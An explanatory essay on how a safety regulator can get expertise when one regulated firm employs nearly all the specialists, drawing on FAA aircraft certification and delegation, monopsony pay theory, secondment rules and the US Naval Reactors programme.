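# Staffing a regulator when the regulated firm employs nearly all the experts

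## Why one employer for nearly all the specialists is a problem for a regulator

A safety regulator needs people who understand the technology to decide whether a product or a plant is safe enough. For some technologies, nearly all of those people work for the one firm or government programme that the regulator must oversee. This problem has come up with naval reactors, airliners, early nuclear power and banks, and now with the companies that build the most capable AI models.

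In an early case, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, reviewed its own work on the Boeing 747-400's advanced flight management system in 1989. The review found that FAA staff did not know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements or to verify that the system met the standards. They had handed practically all of the certification work to the manufacturer's engineers. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, a study of how the FAA certifies new designs, adds that the branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of test plans, while branches in more settled fields, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least.

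### How it differs from a shortage and from capture

A monopsony is a market with a single buyer. In an expertise monopsony, one firm or programme employs nearly all the people qualified in a specialty. The regulator then risks losing its independent judgment, meaning its ability to reach and defend a conclusion about safety without relying on the firm's own conclusion.

Expertise monopsony differs from a general shortage of experts. Under monopsony there may be plenty of experts, but they all work for the regulated firm. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) describes a general shortage across nearly all of British defence, with too few suitably qualified and experienced people both to do the work and to check it. Training more of them would help with both. Downer draws a contrast with health and safety inspectors, who cannot visit every burger restaurant but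 know how to inspect a kitchen, so they can visit a sample and judge the rest from it. An FAA engineer could not have done the same with an unfamiliar flight computer, however much time the agency allowed.

The problem also differs from capture by lobbying or bribery. Posner (2014) uses "regulatory capture" for the subversion of an agency by the firms it regulates, and adds that capture implies a conflict that the firms have won. In the standard economic account, they win by offering regulators private benefits, such as a well-paid job later on. *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture* (Weber 2012) lists governments' established defences against this: anti-bribery laws, recusal, forced sale of shares, limits on later employment in the industry and rotation of staff. None of these helps an honest examiner see whether a calculation is right. As Weber notes, they also shrink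 the pool of people willing to serve as regulators. This can make matters worse where one firm employs nearly all the specialists, because the pool is already tiny.

Weber also points out that the standard account assumes that the regulator understands the market. Corrupt officials exploit the gap between what they understand and what the public can see, which an official who does not understand the market cannot do. Weber therefore adds a layer to the usual model, in which citizens are the principal and the regulator is their agent. When a regulator relies on industry for information, industry becomes the regulator's agent, with an agent's usual opportunities to serve itself. He calls this "complexity capture" and stresses that it also affects public-spirited officials who would never take a favour.

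The terms "dependence" and "capture" are not used consistently. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* lists industry's monopoly on technical expertise as a means of capture. Still, it helps to use "dependence" for a regulator that lacks the knowledge and "capture" for one that has stopped serving the public, because the remedies differ. The two conditions can reinforce each other, because when one firm employs nearly all the specialists, a regulator's specialist who wants to stay in the field has only one other place to work.

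### Why the knowledge stays with the firm

Much of what the specialists know is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and which is not fully written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, looked for it in the historical record of nuclear weapons and in the designers' recollections. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Later builders would have to reinvent part of the craft even with the documents.

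The physicists of the wartime bomb project underestimated the engineering it would require. According to an article in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on those engineering tasks.

A regulator needs more than full access to the firm's files. Deciding whether a design complies with a rule often takes judgment, and Downer argues that the FAA would judge badly even with unlimited money, because its staff lack what he calls "technical intimacy" with the aircraft. The company engineers who act on the FAA's behalf usually have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess.

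That experience often comes from equipment that nobody else has. In January 2012, a problem appeared in the cooling water of a prototype core that Britain's naval reactor programme ran at Dounreay in Scotland. Further tests found that low levels of radioactivity were escaping through a microscopic breach in the metal cladding around the fuel. According to the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *DNSR Annual Report 2013/2014*, the regulator learned of the problem at once, agreed the limits for further testing, required extra controls and inspected them. But the people who ran the tests on the programme's plant learned things about an ageing core that they could pass on only in part in a written submission.

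Secrecy makes expertise harder to find outside the main employer. In an open field, universities and rival firms learn from publications and from people who change jobs. Classification prevents most of this for weapons and submarine reactors, and trade secrets prevent some of it for commercial products. British law also excludes submarine reactors and nuclear weapon design from the civil licensing system, so civil nuclear inspectors have fewer chances to learn about them.

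Downer calls the resulting barrier inevitable, but his evidence does not require that conclusion. People with tacit knowledge can change employers, and in the 747-400 figures, FAA staff kept more of the work where the technology was less new. A regulator could therefore lower the barrier by hiring specialists from the firm, although they would lose access to its equipment and their knowledge would start to become outdated.

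### Ask, check, reproduce

How much a regulator has to know depends on what it is deciding. There are three levels of competence to distinguish: asking the right questions, testing the firm's answers, and producing an answer without the firm. The bird-strike test for jet engines, one of Downer's examples, illustrates all three levels. Testers run a new engine up to high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Engines are expensive, so each test is meant to recreate the worst strike the engine could meet.

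A regulator needs some knowledge even to **ask** how fast the bird should fly in the test and which part of the engine will fail first. Someone who assumes that a faster bird makes the test harsher, for example, would not know that the choice of speed is disputed. Critics of the FAA's 200-knot test speed point out that aircraft may fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that going above 200 knots makes the test milder. Each fan blade cuts a slice from the bird, and the bird's speed changes both the mass of the slice and the angle of impact. According to the FAA, the stress at the blade's critical point is highest at about 200 knots. The Airline Pilots Association doubts that anyone has proved this.

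Suppose the manufacturer answers that the leading edge of the fan blade takes the worst stress. That is correct for most modern engines of this type, but a heavier or faster bird can shift the weak point to the root of the blade. On some wide blades, the danger may instead be a shock wave that damages the trailing edge, or a blade that twists in its mounting and hits the next one. To check the answer, the regulator's engineers would go through the stress figures for this blade, find out why the manufacturer ruled out the other failures, and perhaps insist on a run at another speed. They would need the firm's data and a good knowledge of how similar blades have failed, but they would not need to be able to design a blade.

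To **reproduce** the answer, the regulator's staff would model the bird and the blade themselves, using their own material data, and settle on the weak point and the speed before looking at what the manufacturer had found. Downer says the expertise behind the test includes systems engineers, materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists, and this is one of many tests on one of many systems. In his view, the FAA has long lacked the budget and staff even to regulate a modern aircraft in full, so it could not reproduce every answer.

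Most decisions don't require the regulator to reproduce the firm's work. Being able to ask questions is enough for choosing where to inspect, demanding a fuller safety argument, or accepting a small change to a design with a long service record. Approving a new design requires checking the firm's work, and so does letting a plant keep running after a fault, as at Dounreay. Reproducing the work is worthwhile when the firm contests a refusal, because the regulator must then defend a figure of its own, and when a decision depends on a single calculation whose errors no test would reveal before they caused harm. It can also be necessary for setting standards, because if only the firm can derive a figure like 200 knots, the firm in effect writes the rule.

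A regulator can judge independently only if its staff can check the firm's work. By the FAA's own account, its staff could not do this for the 747-400's flight management system. They could also add little to the test requirements, so they were struggling even to ask the right questions.

### What a single employer does to pay

It is natural to assume that the regulator lacks specialists because the firm pays them so much more. The theory of monopsony points the other way. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of the research, measure an employer's power by how strongly its workforce responds to its own wage:

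η = ∂ log L / ∂ log w

Here L is the number of people the firm employs and w is the wage. If η is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10 per cent loses about 20 per cent of its staff. Under perfect competition η is infinite, and a firm that cuts pay at all loses all its staff.

When η is finite, a firm that wants one more engineer has to offer a higher wage, and if it cannot pay people differently it must give the same rise to everyone already there. The extra engineer therefore costs w(1 + 1/η), more than the wage itself. A profit-maximising firm hires until that cost equals what the last engineer adds to revenue (the marginal revenue product of labour, MRPL), which gives

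w = η / (1 + η) × MRPL

Most estimates of η for ordinary firms fall between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. Workers receive two-thirds of the value they add when η is 2, and half when it is 1. Workers at a true sole employer can leave only by quitting the field. Other things being equal, the employer's η is therefore lower, and its pay falls further below what competing employers would offer.

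Monopsony therefore does not necessarily produce a large salary gap between the firm and the regulator for the same specialist. A gap can arise because public pay scales are rigid and sit below even a monopsonist's wage, or because several firms are bidding for the same people. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator described such competition in Britain's defence nuclear programme in 2014. Some skills were "one man deep", civil nuclear employers were recruiting, and offshore oil and gas was also drawing people away. The ministry had introduced a larger allowance to narrow the difference with civil salaries.

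The example also shows that specialists may have other jobs open to them even when their specialty has only one employer. A submarine reactor engineer may have a single place to work on submarine reactors but a dozen places to work as an engineer. Caldwell and colleagues note more generally that even a very large employer has little power over pay if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes. They add that an employer with this power may not use it, for example because people work harder when paid more. *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, an economic history article, calls isolated markets with only one employer "surely rare" and notes that a handful of employers can also hold wages down. Salaries are therefore a poor guide to whether expertise monopsony exists, and it is better to count how many of the people who have done the work are at each employer.

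When a regulator starts hiring specialists, it becomes the second employer competing for them. In Caldwell and colleagues' model, adding an employer to the jobs a worker considers tends to make that worker more responsive to pay. If the regulator's arrival raised this responsiveness, η, from 2 to 3, the firm's most profitable wage would rise from 67 to 75 per cent of the value its engineers add. The regulator would have raised the pay of the people it wanted to recruit, and a firm can usually respond to a rival offer faster than an employer bound by a public pay scale. Where the state also funds the programme, as it does with naval reactors, taxpayers cover the higher pay at both the firm and the regulator. Pay won't rise in this way if the specialists never seriously consider the regulator's posts. Until somebody trains more specialists, each one the regulator recruits also leaves one fewer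 doing the work it regulates.

### Four views and what divides them

There are four main views on where such a regulator should get its expertise. One is that it should authorise some of the firm's engineers to make findings on its behalf. Another is that government should have its own specialists, who train and spend their careers there. A third is that the regulator should rely on outside bodies, such as national laboratories, that belong to neither it nor the firm. The fourth is that the regulator should rely less on its own judgment, using rules simple enough to enforce with little specialist knowledge.

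Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether a regulator can judge work that it could not do itself. If it can, a small staff able to ask questions and check answers may be enough, and the firm's people can do the rest. If it can't, somebody outside the firm has to be able to reproduce the most important answers. The second is whether people with ties to the firm judge it more leniently. These include company engineers who act for the regulator, former employees the regulator recruits, and outside laboratories that depend on the firm's contracts. The third is whether public pay and training can keep specialists in government long enough for them to be useful. If not, the regulator has to borrow other people's experts or write rules that need fewer of them.

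## The case for using the firm's own people

Supporters argue that because so much of the specialists' knowledge is tacit, a regulator has to borrow the specialists themselves. Otherwise it would have to build a parallel staff, which in aviation would be very large. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA estimated that the agency would need nearly $2 billion and 10,000 more employees to stop relying on manufacturers to run their own certification tests (Naylor, 2019, *Boeing's Not Alone In Companies That Government Agencies Have Let Self-Regulate*). The FAA's entire aviation safety organisation had 7,477 staff in January 2026 (FAA, *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*). Boeing's commercial aircraft business employs about 48,000 people (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

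Money would not solve the whole problem, because engineers with no aircraft to build would gradually lose their practical knowledge. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, a public body that second-guessed every design decision would always ask for more safety than the public would pay for, because it would face scrutiny only after accidents.

A regulator can use the firm's people in three ways. It can delegate work to them while they stay at the firm, so that they make findings on the regulator's behalf. It can take them on secondment, so that they work at the regulator for a time and then go back. Or it can hire them permanently.

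### Delegation, step by step

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. The FAA's *Original Design Approval* divides the process into five phases: conceptual design, requirements definition, compliance planning, implementation and post-certification.

In the first two phases, the company describes the aircraft and the FAA decides which safety rules apply to it. If the design has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

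The company then writes a certification plan describing how it intends to show that the design complies with each rule, for example by a flight test, a laboratory test or a calculation. In the plan, the company also proposes which decisions the FAA will make and which it will leave to designees. The FAA reviews the plan and can insist on keeping more decisions.

The FAA's (2022) type certification order for its staff splits the implementation phase into generating data, substantiating compliance and finding compliance. The company's engineers run the tests and calculations, then write reports arguing that the results satisfy the rule, which the FAA calls "showing" compliance. Someone acting for the government, either an FAA engineer or a designee on the company's payroll, reads the reports and decides whether the argument holds. This decision is the finding of compliance, and a designee's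 finding has the same effect as the FAA's own. Once all the findings are complete, the FAA issues the certificate.

According to Downer, the FAA in principle keeps the most important decisions. It writes the regulations, designs the tests, reviews the criteria for analysing the results, and decides whether the aircraft complies. Designees do the routine work. In practice, he argues, even this limited role became too much for the agency as aircraft grew more complex. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees under the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330 per cent, while the number of certification staff rose by 31 per cent. The number of designees per member of staff rose from about three to eleven, and by 1992 it was more than thirty in some of the sections that handled the most complex systems. In 1993 Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed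 the Government Accountability Office), concluded that designees were carrying out 90 to 95 per cent of all regulatory activities.

The FAA and the industry have planned to go further. Their joint guide to certification describes a transition to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in a company's compliance work. *FAA Product Certification Process*, a reference article that draws on the guide, describes a stage at which the FAA accepts a company's data without a review or separate finding by its own staff or a designee, because it has already judged the company competent.

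### From individual designees to company units

In the older form of delegation, the FAA appoints an individual as its designee. The manufacturer usually nominates an experienced engineer, and the FAA first reviews the engineer's qualifications, work history and job performance. The manufacturer pays the designee's salary, but an FAA adviser oversees the work. The two get to know each other, so a designee with a concern has someone to call at the agency.

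Delegation to whole organisations began in the 1950s, when the government could not keep up with the makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Similar schemes for repair stations and airlines followed, each with its own rules. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) replaced them with a single scheme, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company is the ODA holder, and its ODA unit is a group of at least two people who perform the functions the FAA has authorised.

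Under the 2005 rule, the company chose the members of the unit and had to assess them periodically. The FAA did not regard itself as appointing them. It would review the company's choices until the company had shown it could select qualified people, and it expected that experienced companies might eventually choose without review. Boeing, Piper Aircraft and the main aerospace trade association thought even this much review was too much, arguing that reviewing individuals contradicted the idea of overseeing a system.

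The FAA argued for the change mainly as a better use of its own staff, because supervising one organisation took less effort than supervising many individuals and left more time for critical work. It also said that the organisations already in its schemes produced approvals as good as its own. To qualify, a company needed a group of engineers with experience of working together and with the FAA, which excluded new firms however talented their staff. The FAA could withdraw an authorisation at any time and for any reason, and the company could not appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. The agency denied that it was introducing self-certification, on the grounds that in law a designee acts independently of the employer when performing a delegated function.

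Fourteen of the 36 parties that commented opposed the rule, including United Airlines and the unions representing FAA technical staff and air traffic controllers. One commenter predicted that overseeing systems would give the FAA a less specific and less technical view of the work and reduce safety over time. The FAA disagreed, pointing to the organisations it already managed this way. But the commenter had identified a real drawback. The FAA learned how a particular engineer reasoned when it oversaw individual designees, whereas with a company unit it could learn instead how well the company's procedures worked, which is easier to audit but less informative about any single judgment.

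Congress partly reversed the change in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures*, an order issued in October 2025, puts several of the new requirements into effect. When it published the draft, the FAA said that at companies whose ODA covers type certificates, it would approve each unit member the company selects and assign FAA advisers to those members. Companies could not interfere with unit members, who could talk to the FAA directly. PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*, a summary of the final order, indicates that these provisions remained after the consultation. In March 2026 the FAA added ethics training for everyone in an ODA unit.

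The FAA has kept the company-level approach for routine oversight. In its answers to questions about the new order, the FAA (2025) says its teams will schedule surveillance by risk over one to four years instead of inspecting at fixed intervals. The order should also reduce the number of individual designees over time in favour of ODAs, according to *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from the aviation trade association NATA.

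At the end of 2025 the FAA counted 8,452 designees, but only 1,889 of them worked in aircraft certification. Most of the others test pilots and mechanics or carry out medical examinations. There were also 72 ODAs, of which the Aircraft Certification Service oversaw 63. The number of designees had fallen from about 13,400 in 2004, which may be partly due to the move to company units, whose members the FAA did not appoint individually. Boeing remains an ODA holder, and the FAA renewed its authorisation for three years from June 2025, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025).

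### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

If designees do most of the work, what does the FAA contribute? Downer argues in *Trust and technology* (2010) that the agency mostly assesses the people who build aircraft, and assesses the aircraft only indirectly.

The argument starts from the view, widely accepted in aviation, that an aircraft could meet every standard, pass every test and still be unsafe. Somebody has to judge whether the tests were the right ones and whether the results mean what they appear to mean. The manufacturer's engineers are best able to do this, but the public has reason to doubt them because the manufacturer pays them. The FAA is accountable to the public but lacks the knowledge. So the FAA vouches for the engineers, who vouch for the aircraft, an arrangement Downer calls "second-order" regulation.

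This helps only if the FAA can judge engineers without being able to do their work. Downer thinks it can, drawing on a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. Contributory expertise is the ability to take part in a field's technical work, while interactional expertise is enough familiarity to hold a proper conversation with those who do. FAA staff may be unable to design a flight computer, but they spend years talking to people who can. They hear which engineers others respect, who cuts corners and which project is making people nervous. In terms of the three levels of competence, they can ask questions and judge the person answering, even when they can't check the answer.

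Other regulators work in a similar way. One at Britain's Ministry of Defence told an interviewer in 1996 that a single organisation could contain groups he wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine and others that were perfectly all right for safety-critical work. A regulator in the oil industry said he asked contractors to consult him before replacing key people. In 1998 the US National Research Council recommended that the FAA focus its engineering effort on the quality of manufacturers' design teams and processes, rather than on finding problems in specific designs.

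Downer also cites the GAO's review of training records for 90 FAA certification engineers. It found that 43 per cent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification, while many had taken courses in management and human relations. He reads this as confirmation that the FAA's main job is to judge people, but the finding is equally consistent with an agency that had let its technical skills decline.

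Second-order regulation also depends on who supplies the gossip. One engineer told Downer that an engineer's peers are the best judges of who is competent and who only sounds competent. In civil aviation those peers are spread across Boeing, Airbus, the engine makers, the airlines and many suppliers. If one firm employed nearly all of them, the regulator would learn about an engineer's reputation only from colleagues at that firm. It could still find out which engineers were careless, but it would struggle to notice a mistake they all shared.

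Shared assumptions cause trouble even in a field with many employers. People in aviation tend to define a safe aeroplane as one that does not crash. Critics say this makes it hard for the FAA to require measures that help passengers survive a crash, such as smoke hoods and backward-facing seats. Yet by the usual estimate, the impact itself is survivable in about 80 per cent of US airline accidents. A regulator that relies on specialists for its judgments will tend to adopt their definition of the problem too.

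### Secondment

A specialist seconded from the firm works in the regulator's office, on the regulator's questions, with recent knowledge of the technology. The regulator doesn't have to persuade the specialist to give up a career, and it can ask for a different one when the technology changes. The firm has a reason to agree because it gets back somebody who knows how the regulator thinks.

A secondee has two employers, but the firm usually controls the things that matter most to a career. It can keep paying the salary, with or without reimbursement from the regulator. With reimbursement, the firm no longer subsidises its own oversight, and the regulator can borrow someone its own pay scale could not attract. But the secondee is still on the firm's payroll, with the firm's pension and often its bonus scheme. The regulator can direct the daily work and write an appraisal, but the firm's managers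 decide how much that appraisal counts towards promotion.

The right of return makes most people willing to go, but it also gives them a reason to stay loyal to the firm. Suppose an engineer on an 18-month secondment reviews a calculation by the department she will rejoin. Even without any threat, she knows that a finding against the department would delay its project, and that she will soon be asking its managers for her next assignment. She may be scrupulous anyway, but the regulator will struggle to prove that to anyone who doubts her conclusion.

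Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, for example, a federal agency can bring in staff from state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some non-profit organisations. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The agency, the home employer and the employee sign an agreement that sets out the duties and who pays. The agency may cover all, part or none of the salary.

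The agency can give the person a temporary federal appointment or take them on detail. People on detail stay on the home employer's payroll, and the two organisations can agree on who supervises them. They still count as federal employees under the criminal law on conflicts of interest, so they may not take part in a matter that would affect the home employer's finances unless the agency grants a waiver. The Act also lets a federal employee spend time at an eligible outside body, but the employee must agree to serve in the government afterwards for at least as long as the assignment lasted.

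Commercial companies are not eligible, so the FAA could use the Act to borrow a professor of aerodynamics but not a Boeing engineer. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, uses the Act to bring in academics who help decide on grants. They step aside when their own university applies, but the foundation loses little of their help because most applications come from elsewhere.

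**Recusal**, the rule that people must stay out of matters involving their home employer, works much less well when there is only one firm to regulate. A secondee from that firm would have to stay out of nearly everything the regulator does. The regulator could narrow the rule to cover only the secondee's own former projects, but the secondee would still be judging their employer. Or secondees could explain the technology and suggest questions while the regulator's own staff made the decisions. This would be useful, but the staff would need to know enough to notice when an explanation is slanted.

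After the posting, a cooling-off period bars the secondee for a fixed time from working on matters they handled at the regulator or representing the firm before it. This limits the firm's ability to exploit inside knowledge, but it has little effect on the secondee's loyalty during the posting, because they still have a job at the firm to return to.

A **no-return** rule deals with loyalty more directly, since the firm can no longer reward or punish the person by deciding their next job. It is also the safeguard recruits are least likely to accept. An airline engineer who promised not to go back to one airline could join another, but a specialist whose field had only one employer would have to leave the field, and would probably agree only in return for a lasting government job.

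### Hiring from the firm permanently

A permanent recruit from the firm brings some of its tacit knowledge, such as which calculations the engineers themselves distrust, which tests they dropped to save time, and who will answer questions candidly. With enough such recruits, the regulator could check the firm's work and would rely less on its own judgment of the people who did it. Unlike a designee or a secondee, the recruit also works only for the regulator.

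The FAA relies heavily on experience that its recruits gained elsewhere. The average employee joins its safety organisation at 46, according to the FAA. New inspectors and engineers get one to 15 weeks of initial technical training. Training this short makes sense only if somebody else has already trained them, and the agency sets its experience requirements accordingly.

Some of what a recruit knows, such as the details of the current design, the firm's software tools and who is in charge, may be of little use after one redesign or reorganisation. An understanding of how a metal structure cracks lasts much longer, which may partly explain why FAA staff delegated less in structures than in flight computers. But it does not last for ever. Downer notes that composite materials have challenged design methods that grew out of metallurgy. The FAA's safety-critical staff retire at 66 on average,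 so somebody who joined at 46 and retired at that age would spend 20 years away from the work. A regulator that depends on recruits from industry therefore needs a steady supply of them, or some way for its staff to go back and see how the work has changed.

The FAA has had too few specialists of its own. It once set up a programme of in-house specialists to take back work it had delegated, and identified 23 areas that each needed a specialist. Downer reports that the programme had authority for only 11 posts and had filled eight.

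Recruits also bring conflicts of interest, some of which are easy to remove. They can sell their shares in the firm, and US law lets an official defer the tax when the government requires the sale. Share awards that the firm has promised but not yet handed over are harder to deal with, because recruits must either lose them or accept a payment from the firm when they leave. A fixed pension that the recruit has already earned creates little conflict unless a regulatory decision could threaten the firm's ability to pay it. If the pension depends on the firm's share price, the recruit can often move the money elsewhere.

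Friendships and pride in past work are different. A recruit may have to review a design he helped to draw, or tell a former colleague that her analysis is wrong. The regulator can only assign such cases to somebody else. US ethics rules generally keep new officials away from matters involving a former employer for a year unless their agency authorises them to take part. When there is only one firm to oversee, this rule keeps recruits out of most of the regulator's work in the year when their knowledge is freshest.

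Staff hired from industry may also go back to it. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* describes an FAA head of aviation safety who had left the agency for a trade group that advocated for Boeing and then returned. A ban on going back to industry would remove the incentive to favor a future employer, but it would deter some of the people the regulator most wants to hire. Supporters of hiring from industry would rather accept some movement between the two than do without the knowledge.

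### Objections and replies

Critics of delegation say that designees have conflicting loyalties to the regulator and to their employer. Several official reviews have replied that both want safe aircraft, because crashes are public, investigators usually establish the cause, and passengers and airlines avoid an aircraft with a bad reputation. Downer gives the example of the DC-10, which had a run of well-publicised accidents in the 1970s and 1980s. Airlines cancelled their options to buy it, few bought its successor, and its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing.

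The DC-10 shows that a bad safety reputation can ruin a manufacturer, but not that fear of ruin always makes manufacturers careful. Downer points out that companies stake their future on a new aircraft, so delays in certification can also threaten them. Brookings argues that the prospect of a crash did not stop Boeing from cutting corners on the 737 MAX under pressure from its competitor. If self-interest were enough to make manufacturers careful, the FAA would not need to certify anything.

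Another objection is that the firm may put pressure on these employees. In a document about Boeing's ODA, the Senate Commerce Committee refers to continued reports of undue pressure on unit members, citing the transportation department's inspector general, an expert panel and a whistleblower report. Defenders answer that designees need better protection, which the new bans on interference and the direct line to the FAA are meant to provide. According to AirlineGeeks, the FAA said when it renewed Boeing's authorisation that it had monitored specific criteria, including policies against interference, and had seen improvements in most areas.

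Opponents of the 2005 rule also said that the FAA should hire more inspectors instead. The FAA replied that the new scheme took no money from hiring, and that critics exaggerated a few bad cases because they did not realise how widely the FAA already used designees. According to AVweb's *GAO Criticizes FAA Designee Program*, the GAO's 2004 review found that the FAA monitored its designees inadequately and inconsistently, but the review identified no systematic safety problems. The second finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agency that monitors poorly is less likely to find the problems that exist.

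The hardest objection to answer is that complexity, the main reason to delegate, also makes delegation more likely to fail. Brookings says the conditions in which delegation tends to fail include complexity that the agency struggles to follow, and a firm with reasons to withhold information and enough political influence to get its way. Downer replies that the FAA would depend on the manufacturers' knowledge however it organised the relationship, so criticism of designees is largely beside the point. The GAO similarly called the designee system "not only appropriate but indispensable".

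This shows that the regulator needs the firm's engineers as a source of knowledge, but not that they should also make the findings. The FAA could use their data, explanations and doubts and still keep more of the decisions for its own staff, if it had enough people able to check what the engineers told it.

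## The case for keeping the expertise in government: naval reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme is the model for people who think the state should employ engineers as good as the designers whose work they check. It tries to give the government enough engineers of its own to verify what the designers tell it. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, founded the programme in 1948 and directed it for 34 years. It designs, buys and maintains the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers, and its head office, Naval Reactors, also decides whether they are safe.

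Supporters of keeping the expertise in government agree with supporters of delegation that much of a specialist's knowledge is tacit, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If people gain this knowledge only by doing the work, the government should give its own engineers real work to do. An official who only reads compliance reports will fall further behind the designers every year, but one who writes the specifications, answers the designers' proposals and reads fault reports from the ships has a much better chance of keeping up.

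A government career also removes much of the conflict of loyalty that designees and secondees face. An engineer whose pay, promotion and next posting all come from the government has little to lose by turning down a contractor's design, and she can defend the refusal in her own words. Rickover said of responsibility, "You may delegate it, but it is still with you" (quoted in NASA 2003). On this view, officials must still answer for decisions they delegate, so they need to understand them.

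NASA's study came out of the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, in which NASA compared the Navy's safety practices with its own. The study describes Naval Reactors in detail, but it is not wholly independent, because the office's director of reactor safety helped develop the description and verify its accuracy.

### One office in two departments

Naval Reactors belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. President Reagan set out the arrangement in Executive Order 12344 in February 1982, at the end of Rickover's tenure. Under the order, one director runs the programme in both departments (Reagan Library, 1982). The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The President approves the appointment, which lasts eight years unless the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy agree to shorten or extend it.

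In practice the director is a four-star admiral with the longest fixed term in the American military. The director can therefore outlast most of the people who might press for a cheaper or quicker reactor, and stays long enough to see how some of his decisions turn out. The arrangement is also hard to undo, because the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), which Congress added in December 2025, keeps the order in force until another law changes it.

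In 2003 about 380 people worked at headquarters, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 worked in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors. Twenty-five section heads at headquarters reported directly to the director. Most were responsible for one part of the technology, such as valves or reactor physics, and others managed projects. Everyone in management, including the head of public communications, was trained in nuclear engineering or a related field.

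Two laboratories that work only for the programme, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady, New York, do most of the design work. The energy department owns both and hires companies to run them. Westinghouse ran Bettis and General Electric ran Knolls in 1991, but by 2003 subsidiaries of Bechtel and Lockheed Martin had taken over. Another Bechtel company buys most of the equipment, and many of the 30 to 35 critical suppliers depend heavily on the nuclear navy for business. The main contractors receive their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they earn no extra fee for getting a design approved sooner.

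The two laboratories had about 5,500 staff in 2003, roughly nine for every government employee at Naval Reactors. So even in this programme, most of the specialists work for contractors. The government owns the laboratories, decides what they work on, and employs a smaller group of engineers to judge the results.

### How the programme makes and keeps specialists

Most of the technical staff at headquarters begin as naval officers. Candidates must have taken the right technical courses and earned high enough grades. Three senior staff members interview each candidate, and then the director does. The director also interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor at sea, and makes the final decision himself.

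New engineers at headquarters commit to five years. They take a basic course on reactors, then spend six months at the Bettis Reactor Engineering School, where they all learn nuclear engineering as the programme practises it, followed by more training. At the end of the five years, the office assesses them and offers the best a choice between staying on as naval officers and doing the same work as civil servants.

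Engineers at headquarters are given responsibility early. Even those at the lowest technical rank, "cognizant engineer", draft the government's decision on any proposal about the equipment in their charge. The office expects engineers to answer for their recommendations for the rest of their careers. If a repair fails ten years later, the person who approved it will have to answer for it, provided that person still works there. NASA credits the organisation's stability with making this work.

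The field offices count as part of headquarters. Each laboratory had about 70 government staff on site in 2003, and each shipyard had between six and 20. Senior people from headquarters run these offices and often return to top jobs at headquarters, so they have watched the contractors at work before they decide policy. Most of the government staff at the shipyards are naval officers who once operated reactors as enlisted sailors. They inspect without notice on any shift and can stop an unsafe operation.

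According to GAO (1991), the field staff at Knolls watched two training reactors a week for three hours at a time, and once a quarter they monitored the reactors for 36 hours without a break. The GAO had spent more than a year examining safety at the programme's laboratories and training sites.

The heads of the field offices and main contractors each speak privately with the director at least every two weeks. Captains of nuclear-powered ships write to him every quarter, or every month when their ships are in for maintenance. He can therefore compare several sources, and no single contractor can control what he hears.

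The programme has had no reactor accident of its own, so it teaches its staff about those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Army's SL-1 reactor. By May 2003 it had also held 143 sessions of a seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which stresses the need to seek out minority opinions. To preserve what older engineers know, the office encourages staff to write "Why?" documents recording the reasons for technical decisions. It also names experts in crafts such as welding and heat treatment, who advise every site.

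### How government engineers take a decision

If Knolls wants to change a pump, its engineers write a recommendation without first asking whether headquarters would agree, so that the laboratory has to commit to a view. They must record any dissent among themselves and explain why they did not follow it. They send copies to headquarters and the other main contractors.

At headquarters, the cognizant engineer sends the proposal to everyone with an interest in it, often questions the laboratory several times, and decides whether to approve it. The engineer then writes the reply and circulates it for agreement. The director gets a copy on pink paper at the same time and can put the reply on hold.

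Each engineer who reviews the reply must be satisfied that the change is sound in their own specialty and suitable overall. If the engineers and their section heads cannot agree, the objectors write a dissent and the director hears the arguments. Knolls can still object after receiving the decision, and the office expects it to if it sees a technical problem.

One of the 25 sections specialises in reactor safety. It has no equipment to deliver, so its head is under less pressure from cost and schedule, but it has no veto. The programme holds every engineer responsible for safety, on the view that outside checks should never make the people doing the work feel less responsible.

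This process shows that the government's engineers can ask questions and check the answers, though they do not usually reproduce them. NASA reports that headquarters does not normally review all of a laboratory's calculations in depth, and that it can have the other laboratory do so when it wants such a review. Similarly, one laboratory leads the design of each new reactor while the other reviews it independently.

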